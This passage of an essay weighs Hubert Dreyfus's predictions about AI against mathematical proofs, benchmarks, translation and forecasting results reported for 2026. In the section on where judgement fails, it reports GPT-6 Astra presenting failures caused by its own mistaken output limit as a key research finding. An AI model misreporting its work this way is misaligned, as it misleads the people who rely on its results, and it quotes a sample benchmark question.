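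In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture, and outside mathematicians checked the proof. For infinitely many values of n, the model's arrangements contain at least n^(1 + δ) unit-distance pairs, where δ stays fixed instead of shrinking as n grows. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, showed that δ can be 0.014. Numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1, can describe Erdős's grid. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems whose symmetries produce many more unit distances.

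The isosceles triangle affair gives reason to ask whether this theorem deserved the excitement. Some of the Erdős problems that AI solved early in 2026 were about as hard as a challenging homework exercise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). The unit distance problem was much harder. Noga Alon, a leading expert in the field, thought that every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry had spent time on it. However, the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood complained in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model hadn't credited very similar ideas in earlier work. That makes the proof less original, but finding it still required recognizing that those ideas applied to this problem.

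In December 2026 another internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Under the conjecture, any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference with the function y = x³, which matches the number line with itself. The function and its inverse, the cube root, are both continuous, but the cube root has a vertical tangent at zero, so the match isn't smooth there. The number line still has a smooth match with itself, given by y = x. To disprove the conjecture, the model needed a space that has a continuous match with the sphere but no smooth one.

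Nobody could check all the possible matches one at a time, so mathematicians use an invariant, a quantity that must be the same for any two spaces that match smoothly. If it differs between two spaces, it rules out every smooth match at once, much as the exclusive-or calculation in nim makes it unnecessary to try each move. OpenAI's papers give two proofs based on different invariants. One follows a programme that the mathematician Kim Morrison helped to develop, as Morrison explains in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026). The other has a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

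Checking a proof in Lean is a mechanical task of the kind Dreyfus assigned to the simple-formal area, but he thought finding one took intuition as well as calculation. General language models have produced much of the recent progress in mathematics, which gives his view some support. If faster search through formulas had been enough, these models would have had no obvious advantage over specialised theorem provers. OpenAI, for example, describes the model that solved the unit distance problem as a general-purpose reasoning model, which it neither trained specifically for mathematics nor set up to search through proof strategies.

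The evidence that supports Dreyfus here also counts against him. If finding such proofs takes the abilities of Area IV, then digital computers have those abilities or something that serves the same function, and his forecast of failure in Area IV is seriously in doubt. If it doesn't, he was wrong about what makes Area III hard. Digital computers have also gone well beyond the partial success he expected, judged by the two tests he chose, a chess champion and an interesting theorem.

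Dreyfus's best reply is his 1992 point that games, unlike everyday life, have clear rewards. This fits AlphaZero, which learned from which side won each game. It also extends to proofs, because a mathematician or a program like Lean can find a faulty step. A machine might therefore judge relevance very well in mathematics and still do it badly in conversation.

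## The nonformal area: riddles, open problems, translation and recognition

Dreyfus's examples of Area IV tasks were riddles, open-structured problems, translation in context, and the recognition of varied and distorted patterns. Digital computers now have considerable success at all four, and on some tests they match or beat ordinary people. How much this counts against his forecast depends on how closely the tests resemble the tasks he had in mind, and on what computers still get wrong.

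### Riddles and trick questions

Solving a riddle requires seeing which parts of the question matter. SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 trick questions and everyday puzzles, tests something similar. One of its public questions describes someone putting ice cubes into a frying pan over several minutes while an egg fries, and gives enough figures to calculate how many went in. The solver must then say how many whole cubes are in the pan. The answer is none, because they have melted, so the arithmetic is irrelevant.

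Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%, and Anthropic's model Claude Fable scored 81.9%. The site once said that people outperformed every model, but its makers have since crossed that out. A gap of two points means little with only nine people. A bigger limitation is that the questions are multiple choice, so they supply a list of possible answers, which a real riddle does not. The scores show that a good model is about as hard to mislead as a person, but they are weaker evidence of whether it can think of an answer that nobody has suggested to it.

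### Problems without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, comes closer to what Dreyfus meant by an open-structured problem. It consists of small turn-based computer games that come without instructions. The player has to experiment, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games, but the leading models scored under 1% when the test came out.

In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In another setup, which also preserves the model's earlier reasoning, it scored 99.9%. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. By November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 70.3% in the standard setup and, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*, 100% in the other.

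The model does much better in the setup where its reasoning carries over from one move to the next. This fits Dreyfus's account of people surprisingly well, since he thought their sense of the situation also carries over. But ARC Prize also found that GPT-6 Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules, written in its own shorthand. Dreyfus had complained that researchers picked out what was essential for their programs, but in this case the model did it itself.

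These games are still much tidier than real life, because each has fixed rules and nothing outside the game can affect the outcome. A horse race, by contrast, can be decided by a quarrel in the stable. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the field's claims, called the model's result impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) but expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He suspected that the model would do best where someone can check the answer.

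### Language in context

In 1960 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that no program could translate "The box was in the pen" in a story about a child looking for his toy box. To see that "pen" means a playpen, a translator has to know the usual sizes of boxes and pens. Current language models handle such sentences routinely.

Researchers later built a test around the same difficulty. In 1972, the year of Dreyfus's book, the computer scientist Terry Winograd published a sentence about councilmen who refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. Changing "feared" to "advocated" makes "they" refer to the demonstrators instead of the councilmen, though the grammar stays the same. In 2011, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed using pairs of sentences like this to test machine intelligence. People get about 92% right, and guessing gets 50%. The best program in a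 2016 contest scored 58%, but by 2019 trained neural networks scored about 90%.

Some of the questions were easier than they looked. In "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators", a program can pick the lions just because the word "predators" often appears near "lions". Researchers wrote a much larger set, WinoGrande, and filtered out questions with such giveaways. People scored 94% on it, and the best program of 2019 scored 79%. Word associations had inflated the early results, but GPT-4 reached 87.5% on the filtered set in 2023, only four years later.

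Translation is harder to score, because a text has many good translations. At the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation, which runs the field's main annual comparison, the organisers picked difficult texts and had systems translate whole documents, so that context mattered. Professional annotators then marked the errors. For several language pairs they rated the best systems as highly as the human translation, or higher, although Dreyfus had expected no success in translation at all. The human version in such a comparison may be mediocre, so these ratings don't show that the systems are better than the best translators. Quality also falls in languages with little written text for a network to learn from.

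### Varied and distorted patterns

For years, websites blocked automated visitors by asking people to read distorted letters, on the assumption that machines couldn't. In 2014 Google reported that a neural network could read the hardest of these puzzles with 99.8% accuracy. A year later, networks sorting photographs into a thousand categories made slightly fewer errors than a person who had practised the same task.

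Today's tests of vision are more demanding, and the results are uneven. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) presents 544 questions that people find easy, some in words and some with pictures. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants, so that a model can't do well through a lucky answer to one version.

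The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required them to be right consistently across a family of questions, the average fell to 85.8%. People would lose points under this rule too, since someone who is right 97% of the time, with random errors, gets four questions in a row right only about 89% of the time. The test is also deliberately unflattering to the models, because its designers kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong and that a person would find absurd to get wrong.

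But absurd failures matter here because Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus argued in 1988 that a network without a humanlike body wouldn't generalise as people do. If they were right, such a network should make mistakes that people wouldn't. Models do make such mistakes, mostly in perception. Visual questions accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less on them than on text. But the best models rarely make these mistakes, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a body is necessary.

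Models seem especially weak at counting. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of 21 visual abilities, accuracy on counting ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%, even though the models' overall scores rose. Before GPT-6 Astra was added to the test, eight models had all failed on the same 16% of the 2,876 questions, with three attempts each.

Machines seem to be ahead on other visual tasks. *FlowBench* (2026) tests judgments about where things are in a scene, including after something has moved. On questions such as which of two objects is closer, people were right 87.2% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 94.2%. On questions that depend on a distance threshold, such as how many objects are near another, people scored 71.3% and the model 85.6%. The comparison is rough because the people and the models answered different subsets of questions. People got 84% right when the movement left the answer unchanged but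 68.5% when it changed the answer, mostly because they failed to update their picture of the scene. Dreyfus had thought that people did this kind of updating effortlessly and that machines couldn't do it.

### Forecasting

Forecasting contests pose the same problem as Dreyfus's horse race, which nobody seems to have staged. Almost any fact might bear on whether an election, a merger or a ceasefire will happen, and the forecaster has to decide which ones do. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports a statistical tie, with the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines.

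This is probably the best evidence against the claim that a machine can't cope with an endless list of relevant facts. The bots surely miss things, but as Papert said of the racetrack, so do people. Dreyfus allowed for a machine that beats the average handicapper, but not for one that reads the news and keeps up with professionals on so many subjects.

### Where judgement still fails

The machines do worse on long tasks that require them to decide for themselves what matters. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested them on its own staff's work. In the October round, six models attempted eleven tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate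 Epoch*). In general, the models were better at clearly defined tasks such as coding than at tasks that called for judgement.

GPT-6 Astra made a mistake much like those Dreyfus described. While running an experiment on other models, it set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A careful researcher would have seen that the failures came from a flaw in the setup. Astra had more than enough technical skill to fix the problem, but it failed to tell the essential from the inessential.

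In a further round in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

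The total of zero tasks sounds worse than it is. Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. A test that drops the tasks machines master will keep showing them failing at the rest.

Other tests of open-ended work give similar results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which models had to invent a training method as good as a recently published one they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the published method's improvement. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as animations and architectural drawings, and human judges compare the results with a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects.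 The best agent at the benchmark's release did so on 2.5%.

Dreyfus's defenders can take some comfort from this, because the weakness is close to one he described and shows up most where nobody has spelled out what a good result is. But these tests compare machines with specialists. Most people couldn't invent a training method or draw up plans for a building either, and Area IV was supposed to cover what every adult can do. The scores are also well above zero and have been rising. It would be hard to explain how Fable 5.2 met 82% of Epoch's criteria if machines had no ability to tell what matters.

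### Did the forecast fail?

On the plainest reading, Dreyfus's prediction failed. He expected digital computers to get nowhere in Area IV, and machines without bodies or needs now translate documents and keep up with professional forecasters. The best reply is that he ruled out only the direct reproduction of adult behaviour by discrete techniques, and that most of the tests of machines in this area consist of short questions with a right answer, which leaves out much of everyday life. This is a reasonable point, to some extent, against anyone who thinks the tests settle everything. However, Dreyfus himself chose riddles and translation as examples and offered the activities of Area IV as milestones for machines, so it would be unfair to stop counting them once machines had reached them.

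Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, called Dreyfus's 1965 paper "astoundingly prescient" for its time. They thought he was often right for the right reasons, for example about the trouble computers would have with ambiguity. This impressed them more because he was an outsider, and the experts who promised quick progress should have been more reliable. They thought his main error was to push his predictions to extremes. He didn't foresee that researchers would find new methods for the problems he had identified. They also judged his 1965 claims as written, without letting his later explanations soften them.

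Their verdict holds up well as an account of the first few decades, but it dates from 2014, when their examples of machine success were chess, understandable translation and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The Winograd test was still unsolved, so ambiguity was a good example of Dreyfus's foresight. It is now a better example of the extreme they complained about, because ambiguity was hard for computers, as he predicted, but did not stop them.

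A more favourable reading separates Dreyfus's argument from his forecast. On this view, he was right that nobody could write down the rules for everyday activity, and machines succeeded only when researchers stopped trying to write them and let the machines learn from examples. Martin and Williams offer a version of this reading, comparing language models with Deep Blue's store of grandmaster games, which they call a "material sedimentation of human intelligence". The texts that train a language model likewise come from people who know what a knife is for, and a program can draw on that knowledge without anyone spelling it out. Martin and Williams therefore prefer to see ChatGPT as one part of a partnership in which people supply both the training texts and the prompts.

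The best defense of Dreyfus's view of the body may be that a machine can do without one because it learns from millions of people who have one. But human records don't explain everything. AlphaZero learned chess without any human games, and the games in ARC-AGI-3 were new to the models, which no person guided from move to move. Some of the weaknesses that Martin and Williams saw in ChatGPT have also faded. They found it weak at deductive logic, but models have since proved major theorems. They also said it couldn't learn from its own mistakes, but Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that three recent models improved substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game.

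Another problem with using this reading to defend the forecast is that Dreyfus knew about learning machines in 1972 and doubted them both then and later, so he hadn't simply left open the possibility of learning from examples. The reading is most convincing as a defence of his case against hand-written rules.

Others accept that machines perform well but deny that they understand anything. The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known argument for this in 1980. He imagined himself in a room, following written instructions for answering Chinese messages with Chinese symbols. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer running a program doesn't understand either, however well it behaves.

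Critics reply that the understanding might belong to the whole system rather than the man inside it. Armstrong and colleagues add that the argument only persuades people who already share Searle's intuitions, and that Searle placed no limit on what machines could do. Even if Searle was right, his argument can't support a forecast about what machines would do. A machine that translates a letter correctly has done something Dreyfus thought digital computers couldn't do, whether or not it understands the letter.

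One could try to connect the two by arguing that a machine without understanding will eventually make a mistake that reveals this, perhaps by miscounting the mugs or taking its own error for a discovery. That would make the claim testable, but people make silly mistakes too, so the test would have to show that the machine's mistakes come from a lack of understanding. Armstrong and colleagues drew a different prediction from Searle's intuitions. If brains understand and formal programs don't, a team building an AI from brain-like components should have an advantage over one using standard programming on a computer. In 2014 they thought it was too early to judge. Since then the successes have come from trained networks, which are loosely based on the brain's design but run on ordinary digital chips.
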